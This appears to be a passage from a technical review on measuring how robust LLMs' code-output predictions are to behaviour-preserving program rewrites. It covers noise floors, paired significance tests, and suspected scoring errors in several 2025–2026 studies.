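Estimating the noise floor for a whole benchmark requires knowing how p varies between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed repeated answers from many models and found that if a model's overall accuracy is a, its success probabilities on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model is nearly always right on many questions, nearly always wrong on many others, and right only some of the time on the rest. Two askings disagree on a question with probability 2p(1 − p). The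 average of this probability over the distribution is a(1 − a), which is the share of questions on which two askings should disagree.

For a model with 60% accuracy, that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. The expected loss rate is (1 − a)/2, or 20%, and the expected gain rate is a/2, or 30%. These are the figures in the worked example at the start of this section. A researcher who saw a model lose a fifth of its right answers after a rewrite might think the rewrite had done considerable damage, but asking about the original programs twice could be expected to produce the same loss.

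This is only a rough guide, and the noise floor should be lower at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, Wang found that variation between repeated answers added more uncertainty than the choice of questions at temperature 0.8, but less at 0.2. The studies of rewritten programs also used different settings. Spiess and colleagues ran the leading commercial models at their default settings, as most developers would. Chua and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5, which did not allow it, and they acknowledge that some randomness remained.

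Chance also distorts results when researchers test only variants of programs that the model got right. Some of those right answers were lucky, and the model will sometimes get those programs wrong when asked again. In the example above, its accuracy would appear to fall from 100% on the selected originals to 80% on the variants even if the rewrite had no effect. The fair comparison is between the model's accuracy on the variants and its accuracy when asked about the same selected originals a second time.

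The portfolio score is even more sensitive to chance. If a model has probability p of being right each time, the probability of at least one success in k independent askings is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two variants for each of five rewrites, so with the original there could be 11 versions of a program. For a program that the model gets right only 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 11 askings is

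1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91.

A model with p = 0.2 on every program would thus be expected to score 20% on the originals and 91% on the portfolio, even if no rewrite made a program easier. Most of the models in the Oxford study also got extra attempts after being told that an answer was wrong. Interpreting a high portfolio score therefore requires a control in which the model gets the same number of attempts at the unchanged program.

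### Why temperature 0 is not a complete solution

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between repeated answers, but can hide how uncertain the model is. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 51% and a wrong answer has 49%. At temperature 0 the model gives the right answer every time, so its measured noise floor is zero. A trivial change to the text, such as an extra blank line, could still change the answer. If researchers rename a variable and the answer flips, they can't conclude that the name itself mattered.

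A useful control is therefore an edit that should matter as little as possible. Adding redundant brackets, as in Aditi's study, is fairly close to such an edit, and for both models it led to a higher loss rate than renaming or reordering. Aditi used temperature 0 and ran both models on a single computer, so ordinary variation between repeated runs is unlikely to explain most of the flips. But the bracket result makes it hard to attribute DeepSeek's 31 losses after renaming to the removal of meaningful names. Many of those answers might have changed after almost any edit.

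### A sound protocol

The first requirement is to ask the model about both the original and the variant several times. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), which tests whether models can fix bugs in rewritten programs, runs ten separate conversations for each original and ten for each variant, then compares the success rates. Its closed models could offer five repairs in each conversation, and one correct repair was enough for success, so their success rates measure how often at least one repair was correct. For output prediction, one answer per conversation makes the results easier to interpret.

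Repeated askings make it possible to separate the effect of the rewrite from noise. Let q be the model's chance of being right on the original and r its chance on the variant. One answer to each will disagree on correctness with probability q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Two answers to the original disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and two answers to the variant with probability 2r(1 − r). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

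[q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)] − [q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)] = (q − r)².

For example, if q = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the original and variant disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting the average noise floor of 33% leaves 9%, which is (0.9 − 0.6)². If the rewrite has no effect on the model's chance of success, the remainder is zero, however noisy the model is. Asking the model about each version ten times gives 100 original–variant pairs and 45 pairs within each version from which to estimate these rates. Averaging the remainder over programs counts both harmful and helpful effects, which would offset each other in the net change.

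*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids closed commercial services because they may use unknown mechanisms such as caching. If a service stored its answer to a repeated question and returned it again, the noise floor would look lower than it is.

The second requirement is a paired analysis, which compares each variant with its own original. This removes much of the uncertainty caused by some programs being harder than others. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect between two models near 50% accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces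 it to between 2 and 4.

The standard paired test for right and wrong answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If a rewrite neither helps nor harms accuracy overall, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 questions, in which a new method produces 8 gains and 1 loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ ≈ 0.039. With 25 or more flips, researchers often use an approximation instead, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does. For G gains and L losses, it compares (|G − L| − 1)²/(G + L) with the chi-squared distribution.

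McNemar's test can detect only a net change. With 12 losses and 12 gains, it shows no effect, whether the noise floor is 24% or zero. A researcher who wants to know whether a rewrite affects answers, not just whether it lowers accuracy, also needs the comparison with repeated askings.

The test also assumes that the flips are independent, which is often untrue when several variants come from one program or, as in LiveCodeBench, several programs solve the same contest problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to widen the margin of error when questions come in related groups, or clusters:

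SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the margin widens. If the scores within each cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as one observation. LiveCodeBench's 479 questions would then provide about as much information as 85, one for each contest problem, and the standard error would be roughly 2.4 times as large. For a comparison of originals and variants, sᵢ would be the difference between the two scores on program i.

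This correction can change the conclusion. After renaming, DeepSeek had 60 gains and 31 losses across 295 assignments, which came from only 40 programs. The approximate McNemar statistic is 28²/91 ≈ 8.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.003. That would be strong evidence that renaming improved accuracy if the assignments were independent. Aditi instead drew 40 programs at random from the 40, allowing repeats and keeping each program's assignments together, and recalculated the net change. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results ran from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be zero. Of the six net changes in the table, only Qwen's fall after brackets were added had an interval that excluded zero.

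Similar intervals for the loss rate were all above zero, but Aditi rightly does not treat this as a test of significance, because a loss rate can't be negative and noise alone will usually make it positive. A study that tries many models and rewrites also needs to account for the number of comparisons. Nine models, five rewrites and two benchmarks make 90 comparisons, and about four or five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the rewrites had any effect.

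Finally, the analysis should leave out programs that the rewrite cannot change, as Chua and colleagues do, because even a few of them can distort the result. In Aditi's study, reordering applied to 38 of the 40 programs, which contained 280 of the 295 assignments. On those 280, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.2%. If Aditi had counted the other 15 assignments as failures after the rewrite and compared the result with the baseline of 53.9% for all 295, the rise would have been 1.4 points instead of 5.

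## What did the Oxford study find, and do its large drops hold up?

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that rewriting a program can cut a model's accuracy by up to 70 percentage points, and that some of the largest drops were in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, two of the strongest models they tested. But the first version of their paper reported no change larger than about 8 points. Comparing the two versions suggests that most of the 70 points comes from counting programs as failures when the rewrite left them unchanged.

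### The experiment

The study uses all 479 LiveCodeBench questions and all 800 from CRUXEval. For each of their five rewrites, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska built a separate copy of each benchmark, with up to two variants of each program. No variant combines different rewrites.

The researchers ask the model to complete an assertion, such as `assert f([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) == ???`, and to explain its reasoning in at most 1,000 tokens. If the answer is wrong, they ask again, for up to five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral get only one attempt each.

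A model gets credit if it reaches the right answer in any round, so most of the scores don't measure first-answer accuracy. This matters because telling a model that its answer is incorrect gives it information about the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the function `isAcronym` checks whether a piece of text consists of the first letters of a list of words. IBM's GraniteCode wrongly answered `True`. After the researchers told it the answer was incorrect, it gave `False`, the only answer left.

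The retries helped strong models too. GPT-5.2 first gave 80 as the largest product obtainable from −4, −5 and −4, then corrected this to 20. Its reported score on the unmodified LiveCodeBench questions is 97%, but its first-answer accuracy was about 89%, calculated from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's figures for the number of rounds each model needed. Gemini 3 needed a retry on at most one of the 479 questions.

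### Two versions of the results

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska posted the first version on 15 May 2025. It covers six models that were small even then, with up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The third and current version adds Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, for a total of nine.

The current version dates from 2026, since it cites work published that year. Its new results must date from between 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and 5 May 2026, when Orvalho (2026) presented them in *Towards Assessing and Repairing LLM-Generated Code via Model Checking* at a seminar.

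These are the LiveCodeBench scores from May 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Loop conversion | Mirroring | Renaming | Branch swap | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6 | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| GraniteCode | 34.0 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1 | 40 | 38 | 35 | 34 | 33 |
| Mistral | 32.0 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
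| SemCoder | 48.0 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 42 | 48 |

The new scores for the same benchmark look very different. This table follows the slides of Orvalho (2026), in *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*, which leave out Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Model | Original | Loop conversion | Mirroring | Renaming | Branch swap | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 10.9 |
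| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 27.1 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 30.1 | 9.4 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 15.4 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 62.4 | 40.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 98.5 | 78.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 55.3 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 29.6 |

CRUXEval shows the same contrast. The largest change there in 2025 was an 8-point fall for Qwen2.5-Coder after branch swaps. In the 2026 figures, GPT-5.2 falls from 86.0% to 23.0% after unrolling, and Gemini 3 falls from 76.8% to 24.4%.

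The 2025 version contains 60 comparisons across the two benchmarks. Rounded to the nearest point, accuracy fell in 37, rose in 12 and stayed the same in 11. On average, swapping branches lowered accuracy the most, by about 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 3 on CRUXEval, while renaming lowered it by about 2 points on LiveCodeBench and not at all on CRUXEval. In that version, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska concluded that performance was "relatively stable" under individual rewrites, whereas the current version describes "substantial fragility". Their earlier case for instability was based on the portfolio scores.

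Some caution is needed even with the modest falls in the 2025 version. Four of the small models have different scores on the unmodified LiveCodeBench questions in the two versions, so the researchers seem to have run them again. CodeGemma's score on these questions fell 5.4 points, from 38.6% to 33.2%, and its falls after the five rewrites in 2025 were between 5 and 7 points. The set-up may have changed between the two runs, so this is not a clean measurement of noise, but it is the closest the study comes to a repeated baseline.

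### The same answers, counted differently

SemCoder is the most useful model for comparing the versions, because its answers appear to be the same in both. Its score on the original LiveCodeBench questions is 48.0% both times. The versions also list the share of programs that SemCoder got wrong in the original form but right after each rewrite, and these gains match exactly:

| SemCoder on LiveCodeBench | 2025 version | 2026 version |
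|---|---|---|
| Gains after loop conversion | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Gains after mirroring | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Gains after renaming | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Gains after branch swap | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Gains after unrolling | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gains from all rewrites together | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Score after unrolling | 48.0 | 15.2 |

The six gains on CRUXEval also match. A second run of a language model is very unlikely to reproduce twelve figures to the first decimal place, so the two versions are almost certainly based on the same answers. Yet SemCoder's score after unrolling is 48.0% in one version and 15.2% in the other, so if the answers are the same, the way they were counted must have changed.

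The likely change is in the denominator. The current version counts the "distinct programs" that a model gets right, and apparently divides by the whole benchmark. But a rewrite cannot change every program. The body of `isAcronym`, for example, is a single line:

```python
return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

This line has a comparison to mirror and names to change, but no loop statement to convert or unroll and no `if` with an `else` to swap. If the denominator is still 479, the function counts as a failure for every model under each of the three rewrites that can't be applied.

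The figures support this reading. All 40 scores after a rewrite in the 2026 LiveCodeBench table match a whole number of programs out of 479. For instance, 29.0% is 139 programs and 29.6% is 142. Only about 48% of all percentages with one decimal place match a whole number of programs in this way, so it is very unlikely that all 40 scores would match if each denominator were instead the number of programs that the rewrite can change.

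The sizes of the drops support the same conclusion. After unrolling, every model loses between 67% and 76% of its original score. CodeGemma loses 67% of a score of 33.2%, and Gemini 3 loses 70% of a score of 100%. Such different models are unlikely to be almost equally fragile, but dividing every score by the total number of programs, including those the rewrite doesn't apply to, would produce similar percentage losses. Suppose a rewrite applies to 30% of programs and does no harm. A model that originally got every program right would appear to fall by 70 points, and one that got a third right would appear to fall by 23. The reported drops are 70.4 points for Gemini 3 and 22.3 points for CodeGemma.

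This also undermines the paper's comparison between models. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska take the large drops of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 as evidence that high accuracy does not imply robustness. But if the denominator is wrong, the most accurate models have the largest drops because the error lowers high scores more than low ones.

### What the scores become after a correction

If c is a rewrite's coverage and s is the share of rewritten programs that a model gets right, a score that counts untouched programs as failures is

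reported score = c × s.

The 2025 scores appear to be percentages of the variants that the researchers actually tested, which would make them estimates of s. Dividing SemCoder's later score by its earlier one gives c ≈ 15.2/48.0 ≈ 0.32 for unrolling. The other four models in both tables give ratios between 0.28 and 0.34, though these are less reliable because the models appear to have been rerun. Pooling all five gives 0.31. Dividing the reported scores of GPT-5.2 (29.0%) and Gemini 3 (29.6%) by this pooled ratio gives about 92% and 94% on the programs that were actually unrolled.

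Gemini 3 gave the right output for an unrolled variant of 142 programs, so at least 29.6% of the programs had one. The true coverage of unrolling is therefore probably between 30% and 32%.

The ranges below use the same two limits for the other rewrites, though the limits are further apart. The lower limit is the highest score any model achieved. The approximate upper limit is SemCoder's ratio, which can be larger than the coverage because a program counts as right in the later table if the model solved either of its two variants.

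| Rewrite (LiveCodeBench) | Coverage | GPT-5.2, reported | GPT-5.2, corrected | Gemini 3, reported | Gemini 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop conversion | 72–91% | 72.4% | 80–100% | 55.3% | 61–76% |
| Mirroring | 81–100% | 81.0% | 81–100% | 76.0% | 76–94% |
| Branch swap | 78–96% | 78.3% | 82–100% | 71.4% | 74–91% |
| Renaming | 99–100% | 98.5% | 99–100% | 68.1% | 68–69% |
| Unrolling | 30–32% | 29.0% | 91–98% | 29.6% | 93–100% |

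The corrected results for GPT-5.2 are no longer evidence that the model collapses when programs are rewritten, but they don't show that it is robust either. They are consistent with almost no harm from any rewrite, and also with a fall of up to about 17 points after loop conversion.

On CRUXEval, the pooled ratio for unrolling is about 0.27. This puts GPT-5.2 at roughly 85%, compared with 86.0% on the original programs, so its reported fall of 63 points shrinks to about 1 point. Gemini 3 comes out at about 90%, up from 76.8% on the originals, so its reported fall of 52 points becomes a rise of about 13 points.

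This analysis is inferred from published percentages. It assumes that the 2025 scores use the number of variants as their denominator, and it can't correct for any difference in difficulty between programs with loops and the rest. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska do not appear to have released the variants or the models' answers. A list of the programs that each rewrite changed would be enough to check the coverage figures. Comparing each variant with its own original would also require the models' answers.

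### Gemini 3's fall after renaming

Coverage can't explain why Gemini 3 falls from 100% to 68.1% when only names change. GPT-5.2 got a renamed variant right for 472 of the 479 programs, so renaming applies to at least that many, but Gemini 3 got one right for only 326. Even at the lowest possible coverage, Gemini 3 got no more than 76% of the loop conversions right.

One explanation for Gemini 3's large drop from a perfect score after renaming is that the model relied on the names. Google released it in November 2025, long after LiveCodeBench became public, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that the newest models may have trained on the benchmark. Their renaming can also change function names, so a model that recognised a contest problem by its names could lose that advantage.

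Several details fit this explanation badly. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after Gemini 3 and could equally have been trained on the benchmark, but renaming barely affected it. It failed 3 programs it had solved before and solved 10 it had failed. Gemini 3 also did well on unrolled programs, which are longer and harder to follow than renamed ones. The scoring was also generous, because if a program had two renamed variants, Gemini 3 counted as failing only if it missed both, with up to five attempts at each. It had solved the original versions of the programs it failed, nearly always at the first attempt.

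CRUXEval offers a further clue. Programs differ in difficulty, so a model should succeed more often on the renamed version of a program it has already solved than on one it has failed. The published scores and gains are enough to calculate both rates:

| Model | Right after renaming, if the original was right | Right after renaming, if the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 88% | 23% |
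| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 | 68% | 62% |

SemCoder and GPT-5.2 behave as expected. For Gemini 3, success on the original makes almost no difference, which would fit many of its failures being random. Technical faults could cause such failures. A slow response might exceed the time limit, a commercial service might return an error, or the scoring program might fail to find the answer in a long reply. The time limit is uncertain because it is five minutes in the paper but 90 seconds on Orvalho's slides.

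This evidence is circumstantial, and one result doesn't fit it. On CRUXEval, only 1.8% of all programs were gains for Gemini 3 after branch swaps, compared with 14.4% after renaming. If faults had struck the original questions at random, more of the affected programs should have recovered after branch swaps. Records of the wrong answers would show whether Gemini 3 returned incorrect outputs or no usable output. Until someone examines them, the 32-point fall is unexplained and only weakly supports the claim that Gemini 3 relies on names.

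The `minPossibleSum` example doesn't settle the question either. Orvalho's slides from 20 May 2026 name GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 as the models that fail on the renamed version, while the paper names Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder. All four may have failed, but the paper doesn't report the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 failures.

### Why renaming seems to help the other models

In the 2026 table, every model except Gemini 3 scores higher after renaming. SemCoder rises 14.4 points, from 48.0% to 62.4%, although replacing names with random strings is very unlikely to make a program easier to read. In the 2025 version, SemCoder scored 49% on renamed programs.

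The difference comes from the two variants. In the 2026 table a program counts as right if the model solves either one, so SemCoder gets two chances at a renamed program and one at the original. The rule that Wang derived from repeated answers gives a rough idea of how much this is worth. If a model's accuracy with one answer is a, its expected chance of being right at least once in two answers is a(3 − a)/2. For SemCoder,

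0.48 × (3 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ 0.605.

Two attempts at the unchanged programs could therefore raise its score from 48% to about 60%, close to the 62.4% reported for renaming. For GPT-5.2, the rule predicts a rise from 97.1% to 98.5%, which is exactly the reported figure, but partly by luck because that model's score also includes retries. For the other five models, the reported rise is smaller than the rule predicts, so none of the reported rises is good evidence that renaming helps.

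Although SemCoder's score rose by 14.4 points overall, it failed every renamed version of some programs that it had solved in their original form. Its gains were 23.6% of all programs, so these losses must have been 9.2%. The rule for chance variation predicts gains of about 19% and losses of about 6%. SemCoder's answers changed somewhat more often than that, so renaming may have had a real effect, but the rule is too approximate to establish one.

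Double chances must also inflate the results for other rewrites wherever a program has two variants. In the 2026 table, they raise scores, while missing coverage lowers them. The first effect is larger for renaming, which has nearly full coverage, and the second is larger for unrolling, which has little. These two effects largely explain the reported ranking, in which unrolling is the most harmful rewrite and renaming appears to help.

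### The portfolio results

In the 2025 version, Qwen2.5-Coder has the most striking portfolio score: it scores 62.0% on the original LiveCodeBench programs and 93.1% when success on any variant also counts. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska argue that a model with a consistent understanding of programs would show a much smaller difference.

The missing coverage does not affect this result, because a program that a rewrite can't change has fewer variants and its original answer still counts. The gains also reflect real changes of answer. For 31.1% of the LiveCodeBench programs, Qwen2.5-Coder failed on the original but gave the right output for an equivalent version, which is a practical reason not to trust a single prediction from this model.

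Chance could still account for much of the gain, since a program can have up to 11 versions. Extending Wang's rule to k answers gives an expected portfolio score of

1 − (1 − a)/1 × (2 − a)/2 × … × (k − a)/k.

The last column below applies this formula to 11 answers about an unchanged program.

| Model (LiveCodeBench, 2025) | Original | Portfolio score | Expected from 11 answers to the original |
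|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6% | 66.8% | 73% |
| GraniteCode | 34.0% | 46.8% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1% | 64.9% | 76% |
| Mistral | 31.9% | 44.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0% | 93.1% | 90% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 84.6% | 82% |

Four of the six models score well below the expected figure, and the other two score about 3 points above it. Most programs probably had fewer than ten variants, which would make the expected figures too high. With seven answers, they would be 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 77% for SemCoder, leaving a larger excess to attribute to the rewrites. On the other hand, models whose answers vary less than Wang's rule assumes would gain less from repetition. The study didn't repeat questions about the unchanged programs as a control, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

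Feedback gives some models even more chances to answer. With five rounds for each of 11 versions, Qwen2.5-Coder could give as many as 55 answers about one program. However, a large gain does not require feedback. SemCoder had no retries, and its portfolio score rose by 36.5 points, the most of any model.

The portfolio gains are smaller on CRUXEval, where Qwen2.5-Coder rises by 13.6 points and SemCoder by 14.9. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska suggest that the models may have seen these programs or similar ones in training, which would make their answers more consistent. CRUXEval also seems to offer fewer variants, and so fewer chances to succeed, which probably contributes to the smaller gains. The evidence is SemCoder's ratio of later to earlier scores for loop conversion, which is 0.49 on CRUXEval and 0.91 on LiveCodeBench. But having fewer variants can't fully explain the difference, because renaming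 applies to nearly every program in both collections, and SemCoder's gains from renaming alone were 11.1% on CRUXEval and 23.6% on LiveCodeBench.

The portfolio score is of very little use for judging the strongest models. GPT-5.2 rises from 97.1% to 99.8% on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 3 stays at 100% and so looks perfectly stable, but it failed on the renamed versions of about 150 programs that it had already solved.

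## How much do answers change in other studies and other models?

On CRUXEval, most models in other studies lose only a few percentage points when the names or structure in the programs change. Losses are larger on LiveCodeBench, where names reveal more, and when one variant combines several rewrites. The most dramatic fall, 23 points for GPT-5.2, probably has little to do with the rewrites.

### Small losses on CRUXEval

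Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval. Eleven are open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other three are commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They used the prompt published with the benchmark, which contains two solved examples and an instruction to complete an assertion and output nothing else.

Each model answered questions about the original programs, about renamed versions, and about restructured versions with swapped operands, swapped branches, converted loops or dead code. The scores are percentages of right answers:

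| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.88 | 34.63 | 34.55 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.88 | 47.00 | 45.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 66.13 | 61.25 | 61.66 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63 | 66.13 | 57.87 |
| Average of all 11 open models | 44.1 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 | 95.79 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 | 87.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 | 76.40 |

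The open models lost about 3 points on average from either kind of rewrite. Of these, Nvidia's two Nemotron models fell the most, by about 10 points on restructured programs. Qwen2.5 14B gained 5 points on the same programs.

Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. By Wang's rule, derived from repeated answers, a model with 44% accuracy could differ by about 3.5 points either way between two runs on the same 800 programs. Seven of the 22 comparisons for open models were significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test, while chance alone would produce about one. All 11 open models also scored lower after renaming. Their results are not fully independent because they were all tested on the same renamed programs, but a small real effect of renaming is much more likely than chance.

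The original and restructured scores appear to cover different sets of programs, so part of the change between them may come from which programs the tool could restructure. All 14 restructured scores match a whole number of right answers out of 712, which only about 7% of two-decimal percentages would do. The open models' original scores match whole numbers out of 800. Renaming doesn't have this problem, because the renamed scores also fit a total of 800.

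The results for renaming agree well with those of Lam and colleagues, who found that renaming lowered accuracy on CRUXEval by 2.4 points on average. They tested 17 models from an earlier generation, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They too used direct answering, in which the model gives the output with no written working. They collected three answers to each question, which reduces noise, and limited each answer to 200 tokens.

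The two groups tested mostly different models and chose different kinds of names, but they got nearly the same average. So 2 to 3 points is a fairly reliable estimate of how much renaming lowers CRUXEval scores when a model has to answer immediately.

### Larger losses from revealing names and combined rewrites

Lam and colleagues ran the same rewrites on LiveCodeBench. These are their average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

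| Rewrite | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | −2.4 | −8.2 | −4.6 |
| Reworded conditions | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Dead code | −8.0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| All three together | −13.2 | −15.5 | −14.0 |

The last column weights every question equally, so CRUXEval, the larger benchmark, counts for more. It also doesn't show that renaming does over three times as much damage on LiveCodeBench as on CRUXEval, while dead code does about twice as much on CRUXEval as on LiveCodeBench.

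Lam and colleagues attribute the larger effect of renaming on LiveCodeBench to the benchmark's descriptive function names. The loss varied widely across models, however. On LiveCodeBench, renaming lowered accuracy by 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 18.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by only 0.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The models whose scores fell most after renaming had started with some of the highest scores, so the gap between strong and weak models narrowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by 23 points on the original LiveCodeBench programs and by 10 points on the renamed ones. Part of Claude's lead therefore depended on the names, perhaps because it was better at inferring what a function does from its name, or because it had memorized the contest problems.

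Combining the three rewrites caused a drop of 14.0 points, slightly more than the 12.7-point sum of their separate effects. A variant with all three is also much further from ordinary code than a variant with one, since it has placeholder names, roundabout conditions and functions that are never called. The 14-point drop comes from a deliberately adversarial test, so the figures for single rewrites are a better guide to what happens when a programmer tidies up a file.

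In the later version of the study, Lam and colleagues report a larger headline figure, an average fall of 23.2% in output prediction accuracy. This is a relative percentage, and it includes the effects of misleading comments, print statements and hints as well as rewrites. A relative fall is a larger number than the same fall in percentage points. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy across both benchmarks fell by about 14 points under the combined rewrites, from 69% to 55%, which appears as 20% in the earlier version's table of relative falls.

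*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing the reliability of coding models, found an average decline of 14.1% after behaviour-preserving changes to code. The similarity to Lam and colleagues' 14.0 points means little, because the *TREAT* average covers several coding tasks.

### Why GPT-5.2's fall is doubtful

GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original CRUXEval programs and about 76% on both sets of variants. Spiess and colleagues call this significant brittleness, but two other experiments in their paper suggest a different explanation.

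One study kept the programs the same and changed their inputs. For each of 684 programs, it generated ten new inputs by altering the original one, then asked models to predict the output for each. A new input can have a different correct output, so this does not test behaviour-preserving rewrites. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% on the original inputs to 79.61% on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed above 99%.

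GPT-5.2 was right on all ten inputs for 56% of programs, compared with 83% for GPT-5 Nano and 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2's predictions were independent and each had a 79.61% chance of being right, the share would be about 10% (0.7961¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain programs.

The other experiment changed the prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only 15% of cases where a program stops with an error. Spiess and colleagues therefore wrote a longer prompt instructing the model to track the type of every variable and to report an error if the program would raise one. They also replaced one of the two solved examples with a program that fails. These changes raised GPT-5.2's score on failing programs to 81%. When they tried the longer prompt on inputs that cause no error, GPT-5.2 scored only 76.17% on the unmodified benchmark.

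Here are all six of GPT-5.2's results on inputs that cause no error:

| Program | Input | Prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Standard | 99% |
| Original | New | Standard | 79.61% |
| Restructured | Original | Standard | 76.40% |
| Renamed | Original | Standard | 75.75% |
| Original | Original | Longer | 76.17% |
| Original | New | Longer | 75.98% |

Five of the six scores are between 75% and 80%, and only the baseline is outside that range. With the longer prompt, changing the inputs changed the score by only 0.2 points. If the rewritten programs had been compared with a baseline from that prompt, their scores would have shown almost no fall.

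Spiess and colleagues found that the longer prompt itself led GPT-5.2 to predict non-existent errors in about 4% of the cases that the model had previously got right. That would account for most of the 3.6-point difference between the two prompts on new inputs, but very little of the 23-point difference on the original ones. The longer prompt also can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.2 scored below 80% with the standard prompt whenever the program or the input was new. It remains unclear why the model scored 99% in only one condition.

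The reasoning setting may partly explain this. Spiess and colleagues called the commercial models with default settings and don't mention how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did before it answered. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none". It recommends that developers who keep this default ask the model to outline its steps first, but the CRUXEval prompt forbids any extra output. With that prompt and the default setting, GPT-5.2 therefore probably answered without reasoning first.

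Scores of 76% to 80% are plausible for direct answering. The best models in Lam and colleagues' study, which were about a year older, scored about 71% when answering directly on the original CRUXEval programs. A score of 99% is not plausible unless something else helped the model.

GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, 19 months after CRUXEval became public. Memorised answers would help with the original questions but not with new programs or inputs. They should also have helped when only the instructions changed, but they didn't. The standard prompt is public too, so recall could conceivably depend on its exact wording, but it would be strange for that to happen on hundreds of questions.

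It seems more likely that the baseline run differed from the others in some way, for example by letting the model reason. The scores are weak evidence for this. GPT-5.2's score on renamed programs, 75.75%, is exactly 606 out of 800, but no whole number out of 800 gives its baseline score of 99.24%, so the baseline must cover a different number of answers. The baselines of the other two commercial models don't match a whole number out of 800 either. Missing responses could explain this just as well as different settings. The Oxford study gives another reason to doubt the baseline, since GPT-5.2 scored only 86.0% there on the unmodified CRUXEval programs, even with retries.

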